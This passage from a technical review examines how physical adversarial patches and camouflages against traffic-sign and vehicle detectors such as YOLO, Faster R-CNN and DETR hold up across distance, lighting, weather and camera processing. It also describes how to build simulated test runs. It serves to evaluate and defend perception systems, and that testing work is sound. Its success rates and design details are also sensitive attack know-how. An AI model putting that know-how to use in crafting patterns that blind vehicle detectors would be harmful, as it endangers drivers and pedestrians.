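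Two replies in 2018 attacked detectors directly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* adapted RP2 to YOLOv2. A poster covering the whole sign fooled the detector in 85.6% of indoor video frames and 72.5% of outdoor frames, while stickers fooled it in 85% and 63.5%. The paper lists moving vehicles as an open question. *ShapeShifter* used expectation over transformation to make Faster R-CNN output a wrong label chosen by the attacker.

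The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that ShapeShifter's signs fooled the detector reasonably well from different distances and angles. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), describes perturbed stop signs that consistently fooled Faster R-CNN in real driving. That consistency is hard to judge without the attack's success rate at each distance and footage of an unaltered sign from the same drive.

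The replies refuted the broad claim that changing the distance or angle defeats any printed pattern, but they did not show that a pattern works throughout a vehicle's approach. The roadside recordings by Wang and colleagues are closer to a test of this, and in them RP2 had a positive gain only within the last ten metres.

A newer physical test also found that the effect fades with distance. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) placed a stop sign in front of a stationary scale-model car at five distances from 0.30 to 0.90 metres. The car ran YOLOv5n, a small YOLO model, for 15 seconds per setting. Their large patches reduced the mean confidence score by 0.32 to 0.36 at the shortest distance, but by at most 0.013 at the longest. At 0.60 metres, a plain black square reduced confidence by 0.146,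 more than any of the three adversarial patches of the same size.

These distances are hard to translate to a road. The large patch in D'Urso and colleagues' study covered about 14.2% of the image at 0.30 metres, which implies about 1.6% at 0.90 metres. A whole 0.75-metre stop sign at 4 metres covers about 1.4% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. By image share, even the study's farthest test resembles the last few metres of a car's approach to a stop sign.

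### Sweeping one viewing condition at a time

Physical tests sample only a few views, whereas a reconstructed scene lets a tester render thousands. Yuan and Zhang optimised each patch from one image, which they call the anchor view, placed it in a 3D reconstruction of the real scene and then moved the virtual camera. They varied nine conditions:

- the camera's yaw, pitch and roll
- its horizontal angle around the object, its vertical angle and its distance
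- its focal length and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image

Each scene has 2,457 views, with 91 values per condition and three slightly varied renderings of each value. The tests covered 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, from a dataset recorded by Waymo's vehicles.

In the object scenes, attacks worked best near the anchor view and weakened as the camera moved away from it. Hiding attacks worked over a wider range of views than attacks that needed one particular wrong label. Rolling the camera weakened attacks less than most other changes, since it leaves the patch's size and shape almost unchanged. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at some distances and angles. Round and square patches performed about the same.

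In the driving scenes, the attack gain fell faster than in the object scenes, and the operational envelopes were lopsided. A car's camera usually views a roadside sign from one side, so the anchor view is already off-centre. Moving the camera in one direction, but not the other, makes the sign more slanted or pushes it towards the image edge. A test that varies the angle in only one direction and assumes the results are symmetric could therefore be badly wrong.

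The envelope also depended on the detector, as YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR responded differently to the same changes of view. Yuan and Zhang suggest that YOLOv8 relies more on local texture and RT-DETR more on context, but they didn't test this explanation. Two detectors can fail equally often at the anchor view and still fail at different distances, so a tester has to measure the envelope separately for each detector.

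The results of these sweeps may not hold on a drive. Each sweep changes one condition and holds the rest at the anchor view, but distance, angle and image position all change together as a car approaches. A pattern might survive each change alone but fail when they are combined. Yuan and Zhang also draw their main conclusions from near and medium distances, where their renderings agreed best with physical photographs, but most of a car's frames come from farther away.

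Training with expectation over transformation widened the range of distances and angles at which the attack worked, and almost all of that benefit came from geometric changes such as perspective, rotation and scale. Training only on blur, noise and compression, or only on reduced camera resolution, left the success rate close to zero across most views. Combining all these changes helped somewhat over distance. Restricting the pattern to printable colours, smoothing it or limiting its strength made little difference to where it worked.

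These comparisons again tested classification, and only in the object scenes. It seems plausible that geometric variation matters for hiding attacks too, but these data don't show by how much.

A test on one street can't show that a pattern works on others, even if it covers every distance. When Yuan and Zhang moved a patch to a different scene with the same kind of object, its success rate fell almost to the level without a patch. Their test used targeted classification, so hiding attacks may transfer better.

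### What one fixed pattern gives up

A pattern that has to work at every distance may do worse at some of them. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues compared two RP2 patterns for YOLOv2, one optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide and the other for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide. Between 4 and 5 metres, the wide-range pattern succeeded in 98.6% of frames, against 6.7% for the narrow-range pattern. But between 5 and 20 metres, it succeeded in at most 6.1% of frames in any 5-metre band, while the narrow-range pattern succeeded in 37.1% to 81.1%. Its average success rate over the whole approach was also lower, at 51.9% against 70.5%.

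Screens that change their pattern as the camera moves give another way to estimate this loss. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached screens to a parked car and switched the patterns by hand as a camera moved around it at a fixed distance of four metres. When each screen showed a single unchanging pattern, YOLOv2 failed to report a car in at most 43% of frames with one screen on the back, and in 74% with a second screen on the side.

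The benefit of switching patterns was less clear. Over a 45-degree range behind the car, the best miss rate among three optimisation methods rose from 74% with one pattern per screen to 81% with two, then fell to 64% with three and 52% with four. With the method that produced the 74%, adding a second pattern reduced the rate to 68%. From the side, a single pattern reached 90%, while two patterns reached at most 12%. These raw miss rates count a car labelled as a bus or truck as a successful attack. The distance never changed, so they don't measure the effect of approaching the car.

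Chahe, Wang and colleagues varied distance in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023). They mounted a screen on a small robot car and tried to make another robot car's detector classify nearby traffic signs as stop signs. The screen showed one of three patterns, depending on the cars' positions.

| Sign | Pattern changes with position | One fixed pattern on the screen | Printed pattern | No pattern |
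|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Switching the pattern on the screen added between 2.8 and 9.9 percentage points. The gap between the fixed pattern on the screen and the printed one was much larger, so comparing a switching screen with a sticker would greatly overstate the benefit of switching. A fair comparison needs to show both the fixed and switching patterns on the same screen. The attack also used a screen away from the sign and aimed to produce a wrong label, so the difference may not be the same size for a pattern placed on the sign to hide it from the detector.

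### A sampling grid for a roadside sign

A test needs enough close views for reliable measurements, but it shouldn't give those views more weight than they have on the road. One solution is to divide the approach into distance bands so that the sign's apparent size grows by about the same factor in each. The grid below does this for the worked example, using a factor of roughly 1.5.

| Distance band | Sign width | Angle at 3 m offset | Frames per pass | Share of the drive |
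|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45–30 m | 17–25 px | 4–6° | 27 | 37% |
| 30–20 m | 25–38 px | 6–9° | 18 | 24% |
| 20–13 m | 38–58 px | 9–13° | 13 | 17% |
| 13–9 m | 58–83 px | 13–18° | 7 | 10% |
| 9–6 m | 83–125 px | 18–27° | 5 | 7% |
| 6–4 m | 125–188 px | 27–37° | 4 | 5% |

The tester can collect the same number of frames in each band and weight each band's result by its share of the drive. Suppose a pattern has an attack gain of 60 points in the two closest bands and none elsewhere. The unweighted average over the six bands is 20 points, but the weighted average is about 7. Both the band results and the weighted average belong in the test report, because a few close frames may affect the car out of proportion to their share of the drive.

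The farthest distance to test depends on the detector. Wang and colleagues recommend setting it where the detector only rarely finds the ordinary object. For their YOLOv2, that is about 20 metres. Their Faster R-CNN still found the ordinary sign in every frame at 45 metres, so a test of that model should start farther out.

Viewing angles should come from the car's path, because a grid that combines every distance with every angle contains views that hardly ever occur. For example, a sign 45 metres ahead and 37 degrees off the direction of travel would have to stand 34 metres to the side. It makes more sense to vary the sideways offset, for example 2, 3 and 5 metres, and calculate the angle at each distance. At 4 metres ahead, these offsets give angles of 27, 37 and 51 degrees. The tester should also turn the sign 20 degrees each way and place it on both sides of the road, since an attack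 can work over a wider range of views on one side than on the other. For a parked vehicle, the plan should record which of its faces the camera can see in each band.

Three offsets, three sign orientations and two sides of the road make 18 approaches. Running each with the adversarial pattern, the unaltered sign, a plain patch and a random texture makes 72 runs, before any repeats or changes of location. That is a lot to drive but easy to simulate, so a reasonable plan is to simulate all 72 and film the approaches where the simulated attack gain changes most sharply from one band to the next, along with a few where it stays flat.

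## Lighting, weather and the camera's own processing

Those 72 runs vary the camera's path and what covers the sign, but not the lighting or the camera itself. The same sign seen from the same spot can produce quite different pixels at noon and at dusk, or through two different cameras. An adversarial pattern depends on particular colours and edges, which every step between the printer and the detector alters.

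### From printed colour to pixel

The table lists in order the stages the pattern passes through, from the ink to the detector's input. Contrast here means the difference in brightness or colour between neighbouring parts of the pattern.

| Step | Effect on fine detail | Effect on contrast | How a test can vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink and paper | Edges soften | Falls, because printers cannot reproduce the most vivid colours | Use several printers and papers, with a colour chart in view |
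| Surface gloss | Disappears under bright reflections | Falls, because reflections brighten dark and light areas alike | Compare matt and glossy prints; move the lamp |
| Illumination | Shadow edges add false detail | Changes with the colour of the light | Change the lamp, or film at several times of day |
| Air | Little change at short range | Falls with distance in haze or fog | Film in fog, or simulate it |
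| Lens | Blurs | Falls for small details first | Change the focus or the lens |
| Exposure | Long exposures smear moving objects | Overexposure erases it | Set several fixed exposure times |
| Sensor noise | Grain hides it | Small differences vanish in the grain | Dim the light, or add noise to the raw signal |
| Colour processing | Noise reduction removes it; sharpening exaggerates it | Rises or falls with the settings | Change cameras, or process one raw file several ways |
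| Compression | Disappears, colour detail first | Changes little over large areas | Save at several quality levels |
| Resizing | Blurs, or turns into false stripes | Falls for small details first | Try several input sizes and resizing methods |

The losses begin when the patch is printed. When Schack and colleagues photographed their printed patch in ordinary daylight, its colours were less saturated and its edges softer than in the original file. Yuan and Zhang note that many attack methods penalise colours a printer can't reproduce, but this addresses only the first row of the table.

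Glare from a glossy surface depends on the viewing angle, so it may affect only part of the car's approach. Suppose a dark square sends 10 units of light to the camera and a light square sends 50. If the surface also reflects 30 units of skylight from each, the light square goes from five times as bright as the dark one to only twice as bright. At night, road signs reflect headlight beams back towards the car, while ordinary paper scatters them, so a paper patch could look almost black on a bright sign. A night test lit by ceiling lamps would not reproduce this effect.

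Haze reduces contrast in a predictable way. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, model the colour $I_d$ of an object at distance $d$ as

$$I_d=I_0\,e^{-\beta d}+S\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $I_0$ is its colour close up, $S$ is the colour of the skylight behind it and $\beta$ measures how hazy the air is. The skylight term is the same for every part of the pattern, so the difference between any two colours shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. In fog that leaves 5% of the contrast at 300 metres ($\beta=0.01$ per metre), a sign keeps 64% at 45 metres and 90% at 10 metres. Coarse and fine details lose the same share.

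Cheng and colleagues combined this formula with simulated lens blur, sensor averaging and colour filters. They fitted the simulation's 15 parameters to photographs of printed images taken from 4 to 40 metres away. Its error against real photographs stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error from only shrinking the image grew from about 0.11 to 0.16. They discarded photographs with reflections or shadows, so the fit doesn't cover gloss.

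Against the detector YOLOv5, patterns computed with plain shrinking hid the people holding them in 22% of photographs on average, at distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, while patterns computed with the fitted simulation hid them in 65%. With plain shrinking, making the random colour changes and noise ten times stronger lowered the success rate to 8%. A tester who pastes shrunken patterns into images therefore can't make up for a poor camera model by adding more random variation.

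### Exposure, noise and motion blur

A sensor's raw signal is proportional to the light it collects, up to a maximum. *RawVLA* (2026), a paper on camera processing for robot arms, describes a simple way to simulate exposure errors on this signal. If $x$ is the raw value on a scale from 0 to 1 and $e$ is the change in exposure value (EV), then

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(2^{e}x,\,0,\,1).$$

Changing the exposure by one EV doubles or halves the signal, and the clip function reduces any value above the maximum to 1.0. Suppose two neighbouring squares of a pattern have raw values of 0.6 and 0.3. At +1 EV they become 1.0 and 0.6, and at +2 EV both become 1.0, so the boundary between them disappears. At −2 EV they become 0.15 and 0.075, which preserves the ratio between them.

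Dim light makes an image noisier relative to its signal. Light arrives as individual photons, and their number varies randomly by about the square root of the count. A pixel that collects 400 photoelectrons varies by about 20 from frame to frame, or 5%. With a sixteenth of the light, it collects 25 and varies by about 5, or 20%, and the sensor's electronics add further noise. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the noise along with the signal. The *RawVLA* procedure therefore adds noise to the raw signal before the camera processes it, since noise added to a finished picture would not be amplified.

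A longer exposure collects more light, but a moving car smears the image. A sign offset sideways by $X$ appears $fX/D$ pixels from the image centre. During an exposure of length $t$ the car moves $vt$ metres, which shifts the sign by about

$$\Delta x\approx\frac{fX\,vt}{D^{2}}.$$

In the example from the previous section, the car travels at 25 miles per hour, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the offset is three metres. The car moves 11 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure.

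| Distance | Sign width | Smear in the image | Smear measured on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 25 px | 0.4 px | 1.1 cm |
| 20 m | 38 px | 0.8 px | 1.7 cm |
| 10 m | 75 px | 3.4 px | 3.4 cm |
| 5 m | 150 px | 13.4 px | 6.7 cm |

At 30 metres the smear is smaller than a pixel and hardly matters. At 10 metres it removes fine detail that the camera could otherwise resolve. A smear of $b$ pixels multiplies the contrast of vertical stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels by

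$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi b/p)}{\pi b/p}\right|.$$

Stripes 5 centimetres wide keep 83% of their contrast at 10 metres, while stripes 2 centimetres wide keep only 18%.

Motion blur is therefore strongest close to the sign, where the RP2 pattern had its only positive gains. A test with a parked camera leaves out this blur and could overstate how well a pattern works if it relies on fine detail at close range. In bright daylight, a 1-millisecond exposure reduces every smear in the table to a tenth, so blur matters mostly at dusk and at night. A simulator can reproduce the blur by averaging several images rendered along the car's path during the exposure. A single blur filter for the whole drive would be wrong, because the smear at 5 metres is 36 times the smear at 30 metres.

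### Why neighbouring frames can differ

Most cameras adjust their exposure automatically. If the car drives into shade with an eighth of the light, the camera may lengthen its exposure from 1.25 to 10 milliseconds, which increases the smear of an object 10 metres away from 0.4 to 3.4 pixels. Once the camera reaches its longest permitted exposure, it amplifies the signal instead, and the noise becomes more visible.

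The camera's automatic adjustment also takes time. Suppose a camera needs half a second to adapt when the car comes out of a dark underpass. At 25 miles per hour, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time, and a camera running at 20 frames a second records ten frames. If those frames are overexposed, the detector may miss the sign whether or not it carries an adversarial pattern. A tester who looks only at distance would see the misses clustered in one distance band and could blame the distance. Logging the exposure time, amplification and white balance of every frame would reveal the cause. Running the same approach once with automatic settings and once with fixed ones also helps.

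Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the sensor row by row instead of all at once, so a sign moving sideways in the image appears to lean slightly. If the camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 720 rows, it needs about 2 milliseconds for the 75 rows the sign covers at 10 metres. The sign moves only 0.7 pixels in that time, so the lean is negligible at this speed.

Flickering lamps are a bigger concern. A lamp that flashes 100 times a second goes through two cycles while the camera reads one frame, so a short exposure records light and dark bands across the image. The camera reads the rows showing the sign at 10 metres in a fifth of a cycle, so the sign may fall mostly within one band. At 20 frames a second, the lamp completes exactly five cycles between frames and the bands stay roughly in place. At 30 frames a second, it completes three and a third cycles, so the sign's brightness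 repeats every three frames. An exposure of exactly 10 milliseconds averages over a whole cycle and removes the bands.

An attacker can also use this effect deliberately. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use LEDs to create stripes on a sign that the camera records but people can't see. They note that the attack threatens a car only if the recognition results stay stable over consecutive frames. Flicker is unwanted when testing a printed pattern, so the tester should record the lamp type, frame rate and exposure time for any run under artificial light.

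### The same pattern through different cameras

A camera's image signal processor removes noise from the sensor data, corrects the colours and adjusts the tones. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four smartphones. One person carried a printed patch and another carried none. When the patch was made with a method published in 2019, YOLOv5 missed the carrier in 35% of photographs from the Canon camera, between 10% and 20% from the Sony and three of the phones, and none from the iPhone. A patch of random noise hid nobody on any camera.

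Each rate comes from 20 photographs, so 35% is seven images, and the difference between 10% and 20% is two images, which could easily be chance. The gap between the Canon and the iPhone is harder to attribute to chance, but the devices also differ in lens, sensor and exposure, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from image processing. Wei and colleagues left exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity out of their camera simulation because these were difficult to model.

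They argue that image processing weakens attacks, but their digital tests don't support this as a general rule. Without extra processing, the 2019 patch caused 12 percentage points more failures than random noise. Under the four processing settings they tabulate, the difference was 14 to 23 points. Other patterns also seem less sensitive to the camera. For example, a pattern by Cheng and colleagues hid people in 74% of photographs from one phone and in 68% and 72% of those from two others.

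Compression can also help an attack. Wei and colleagues tried JPEG compression as a defence on photographs of three of their own patches. The attack success rate rose from about 70% to about 90% for two patches and fell from 95.8% to 93.3% for the strongest. A test should therefore apply the same compression as the car, or none if the car's detector receives uncompressed frames. Saving a drive as compressed video and running the detector on it later can change the result.

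Simulated images need a similar check. Phute and colleagues report that the game engine in their test system applies the standard display brightness curve on Windows, but saves images without it on Linux servers that have no screen. A medium grey that should have the value 0.48 comes out as 0.20 on those servers. Their software includes a setting that forces the engine to apply the curve. Without that setting, the same scene would look much darker on the Linux server than on Windows, and the tester might mistake the difference for an effect of the lighting.

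### Indoor tests of brightness and coloured light

Two older studies changed the light on printed patches while keeping the exposure fixed. Schack and colleagues varied the room's brightness from 4 to 61 lux and set the exposure so that the picture looked natural in the lower part of that range. Their patch for the whole scene worked in dim light, but once the image became bright enough to clip, the detector performed as well as it did without a patch. When they changed the brightness in software instead, the patch worked equally well throughout.

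They also stuck smaller patches directly onto objects and measured YOLOv5's confidence scores. The bottom row gives the scores without a patch in normal light.

| Brightness | Person | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 35 lux | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| No patch | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Brighter light strengthened the attack on the person and the bottle but nearly eliminated it on the racket. Schack and colleagues suspect that clipping affected these patches less, but they call for more tests. They don't report scores for unpatched objects at each brightness, so the racket's score of zero at 6 lux may be partly due to the darkness.

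Under a coloured lamp, the patch for the whole scene failed at hues between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. Changing the hue digitally caused only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees. The patches on objects were weaker at reddish hues. The patched plant's score rose from 0.37 at 248 degrees to 0.80 at 305 degrees, almost its unpatched score of 0.81.

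A coloured lamp changes more than the tint of a scene. Under red light, red ink stays bright and blue ink turns nearly black, while a digital hue shift moves both colours by the same angle and keeps them equally vivid. When Schack and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the lamp, it had to change brightness, contrast and saturation as well as hue, and still matched the lamp poorly. The measurements from this one room don't apply to a road, but digital filters are likely to differ from real lamps in other settings too.

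Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, compared a halogen bulb with an LED bulb. They attached five-centimetre patches to a clear sheet 13 centimetres in front of a camera and placed a green vase at five distances behind the sheet, from 2.5 to 51 centimetres. They left each patch in place while changing the bulb, and kept the white balance and focus fixed. They ran YOLOv2 on 500 frames for each combination of patch, bulb, distance and position.

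The gains below come from the published counts, averaged over five distances and two positions. Each frame contributes at most one detection. Two adversarial patches used vase images from one collection, and the third combined two collections.

| Patch | Gain under halogen (points) | Gain under LED (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, two image collections | 71 | 37 |
| Adversarial, one collection | 71 | 23 |
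| Adversarial, one collection, simpler objective | 28 | −1 |
| Plain white paper | 39 | 9 |

All four patches hid the vase more often under the halogen bulb than under the LED. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had expected the opposite because the LED was brighter. The bulbs differed in colour as well as brightness, so the test can't separate their effects.

When the bulb changes, the patch in the first row loses 34 points and white paper loses 30, so nearly all the effect of the bulb on this patch also appears with plain paper. The patch's advantage over white paper falls only from 31 points under halogen to 28 under LED. The patch in the second row, however, loses about half its advantage. The distance results also need care because only the vase moved. As it moved back, it looked smaller and the patch covered more of it, which may explain why even white paper usually hid it at the longest distances.

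The runs without a patch also show that a detector can be unstable even when nothing moves. Under the halogen bulb, YOLOv2 found the uncovered vase 38 centimetres behind the sheet in only 298 of 500 frames. The scene and camera settings did not change, so small variations such as sensor noise or flicker must have moved the detection score above and below the threshold.

Work since 2025 has added more lighting effects in software. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies digital shadows, patches of light and obstructions on traffic signs. *AdvReal* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the brightness and contrast of rendered clothing to make it look more realistic, and reports that its printed patterns also work under changes in real lighting. Digital shadows are an easy way to find conditions worth testing, but given the indoor results,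 a tester should confirm the important ones with real light.

### What the simulated weather results mean

Phute and colleagues tested fixed textures on a simulated car in nine kinds of light and weather. CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA are published camouflages, and the last column gives results for a texture they computed with their own system, ALLUDE. The numbers are mAP@50 for the detector DETR, so 0 means it never found the car. With ordinary paint, the score was 1.00 in all nine conditions.

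| Condition | Random texture | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
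| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CAMOU and FCA have no effect at clear noon but appear to succeed completely at dusk and night when compared only with ordinary paint. The random texture also hides the car at night and almost hides it at dusk, so these results give no evidence that the computed patterns have any special effect in the dark.

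The comparison is clearest at clear noon and in light and medium fog, where the random texture has no effect. RAUCA and the ALLUDE texture hide the car in all three conditions, FCA hides it only in the fog, and CAMOU hides it in none. In heavy fog, CAMOU does worse than random noise. The published camouflages were also at a disadvantage because their inventors computed them against other detectors, while Phute and colleagues computed theirs against DETR.

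The test used one car, one random texture and a stationary camera. Each score comes from 48 frames of nearly the same view, which probably explains why so many values are exactly 0 or 1. The paper's text describes the view as frontal, but its results table labels it as elevated. The numbers fit the elevated view, since the ALLUDE texture scores 0.00 from that view at clear noon and 0.33 from the front. Phute and colleagues also computed the texture for the elevated view at clear noon, so it kept working when the weather changed, but the test never changed the angle at the same time.

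The simulated rain consists of falling streaks, thicker fog and slightly dimmer light. The listed settings don't include drops on the lens or wet, shiny surfaces, although both could change how a pattern looks from a car.

In their larger study of 100 combinations, Phute and colleagues found that weather had no significant effect on whether an attack succeeded ($p=0.84$). This doesn't contradict the table, because in that study they scored each texture only in the weather they had computed it for, whereas a printed pattern would have to keep working when the weather changed.

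The finding is also tentative, because a moderate effect of weather could easily go unnoticed in this sample. The 86 scored combinations were spread over nine kinds of weather, so each kind had fewer than ten on average, and these also differed in object, camera path and detector.

A tester could use the same adversarial pattern on a stop sign and repeat a few drives toward it in each of four conditions: at clear noon, with the sun low behind the sign, in rain, and at night with headlights. Each condition needs its own controls, because a random texture that has no effect at noon may hide the sign from the detector at night.

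## Building a simulated onboard-camera run

Testers can routinely simulate driving past four versions of the same sign in identical light and from identical positions, which is nearly impossible on a real road. The reliability of the results depends on how the software adds the adversarial pattern to the image. Testers build these simulated runs in four ways.

| Construction | What it keeps | What it loses |
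|---|---|---|
| Pattern pasted into recorded images or video | Real scenery and a real camera | Choice of path, speed and weather; shadows and occlusion, unless the tester adds them |
| Pattern pasted over a placeholder in simulator output | Choice of path and weather; exact object positions | Natural light on the pattern; steady corners |
| Texture rendered inside the simulator | Choice of path and weather; correct perspective, shadow and occlusion | Real scenery and a real camera |
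| Pattern placed in a scene reconstructed from photographs | A real place; choice of viewpoint | Moving traffic; reliable views far from the original photographs |

### Pasting a pattern into recorded images

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, pasted patches onto 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign they derived the perspective from key points on its outline, and the light from its pixel values. A patch pixel with value $P$ then becomes

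$$P'=\alpha P+\beta .$$

Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55, a white patch pixel appears as 0.55 and a black one as 0.15. The same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply to the whole sign and all three colour channels, so the formula can't reproduce coloured light or the edge of a shadow that crosses the sign.

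To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch. The rendered pixel values were off by about 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A full perspective transformation reduced the error in the patch's corner positions to 1.13, from 1.72 when they only shifted and resized the patch.

They also tested the common shortcut of pasting a drawn sign at a random place in a background photograph and rotating it by up to 15 degrees. The rates below include only signs that the detector found when they had no patch, and a wrong label counts as a successful attack. YOLOF is a one-stage detector, and DINO uses a transformer.

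| Detector | 10-inch square, drawn sign | 10-inch square, photographed sign | Two 10×20-inch patches, drawn sign | Two 10×20-inch patches, photographed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The shortcut roughly doubles the success rate of the small patch. Part of that gap probably arises because the researchers also computed the drawn-sign patches on drawn signs, which vary much less than real ones. Lighting explains some of the rest. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting step on photographed signs, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect. Yuan and Zhang found that geometry mattered most, but they varied how patterns are computed rather than how they are rendered for testing.

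REAP can't measure persistence because it treats every sign as a separate still image. Applying its method to a video would also mean re-estimating the sign's corners in each frame, and small errors would make the patch jitter.

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) used 100 dashcam clips, each 40 seconds long, from the driving dataset BDD100K. A patch appears between 1 and 10 seconds into each clip, drifts between random points, and repeatedly grows and shrinks within a scale range of 0.2 to 2. YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model, had an mAP of 0.46 on the clean clips and 0.22 on the patched ones.

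The patch in these clips is not attached to any object in the scene, so it can shrink while the car drives forward. A sticker on a sign would grow steadily and move towards the edge of the picture as the car approached. The patch fills 9.8% of the detector's input at its original scale, so it would fill about 39% at scale 2 if the scale refers to its width. HEART's guide for testers, *How To Simulate Patch Attacks*, warns that a patch can succeed just by covering its target. Mu shows one frame in which a white patch does not have this effect, but the mAP comparison does not include a plain patch as a control.

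A better overlay would track the sign's corners through the clip and attach the pattern to them. The tester still could not change the speed, path or weather of the original drive.

### Placeholders and rendered textures

A simulator removes that restriction. Most work in this field uses CARLA, an open driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. In the placeholder method, CARLA renders a plain green panel, and separate software later pastes the pattern over it. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets*, part of a toolkit for testing attacks and defences, includes sets of this kind with three images of each scene from different camera angles.

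*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows the drawbacks of the green placeholder panel by putting a patch on a shaded pavement in three ways. Pasted directly, the patch has no shadow on it. A colour correction estimated from the panel makes the patch blend in better but leaves visible artefacts. When CARLA renders the pattern as a texture, the patch gets the same shadow and reflections as everything around it.

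Moving from pasted to rendered patches can be a lot of work if the original tester kept only the images. GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, scored only pasted patches, and the released images lacked essential simulator data. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) therefore had to recreate every scene before CARLA could render the patches. Anyone who publishes a simulated test should publish the scene files too.

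Three systems render the pattern inside the engine but do not simulate a drive. *CARLA-GeAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) generates CARLA datasets. According to its project page, it puts a patch on a billboard or the back of a truck. It also supports depth estimation and other vision tasks besides detection. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reused a CARLA-GeAR billboard scene and rendered it from different viewpoints. These scenes are better suited to patches that target objects elsewhere in the image than to stickers on a stop sign.

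Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, compared 23 published attacks on 48 detectors. They rendered 7,200 images per attack, covering every combination of 3 objects, 10 weather settings, 2 elevation angles, 8 directions, 5 distances and 3 locations. A clean set and a random-noise set use exactly the same views. Their success rate is the share of recall that the attack removes:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{\text{recall with the pattern}}{\text{recall without it}}.$$

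If recall falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the rate is 25%, so objects the detector misses anyway don't count in the attack's favour. Attacks on vehicles lowered average recall by up to 50%, and attacks on people by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues suspect the difference arises because the vehicle attacks take three dimensions into account, while most attacks on people use flat patches. Attacks also tended to do worse than in their original papers. Lian's team attributes this to newer detectors and more varied conditions.

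PADetBench is good for finding weak views because it has a dense grid and matched controls. But its images are separate samples, so they can't show how long a run of misses lasts.

*UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects Unreal to a second renderer so that software can compute a texture for the scene in which it will appear. Against DETR, the strongest textures cut detection mAP from 100% to 14.3% in the paper's results table, although its text gives 6.9%. These figures come from the same views used to compute the textures. When the software worked on a sphere, only the side facing the camera changed much, so a camera on another path might record mostly the starting texture. A tester therefore needs to know which views were used to compute a texture before blaming its failure on distance or angle.

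The reconstructed scenes that Yuan and Zhang use are mostly static and accept only flat patches, so they suit a parked car or a roadside sign better than a busy junction.

### Setting up the camera and the drive

For a stop sign on an ordinary road, a texture rendered inside the engine is the most practical starting point. The tester first copies the real camera's settings into the simulator. Simulators usually ask for a field of view instead of a focal length. For an image $W$ pixels wide, the two are related by

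$$f=\frac{W/2}{\tan(\mathrm{FOV}/2)}.$$

The camera in the earlier worked example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image 1,280 pixels wide, has a horizontal field of view of about 65 degrees. Unreal's default is 90 degrees, which gives a focal length of 640 pixels. If a tester forgets to change it, a 0.75-metre sign at 20 metres will be 24 pixels wide instead of 38, and the pattern will seem to fail or succeed at the wrong distance.

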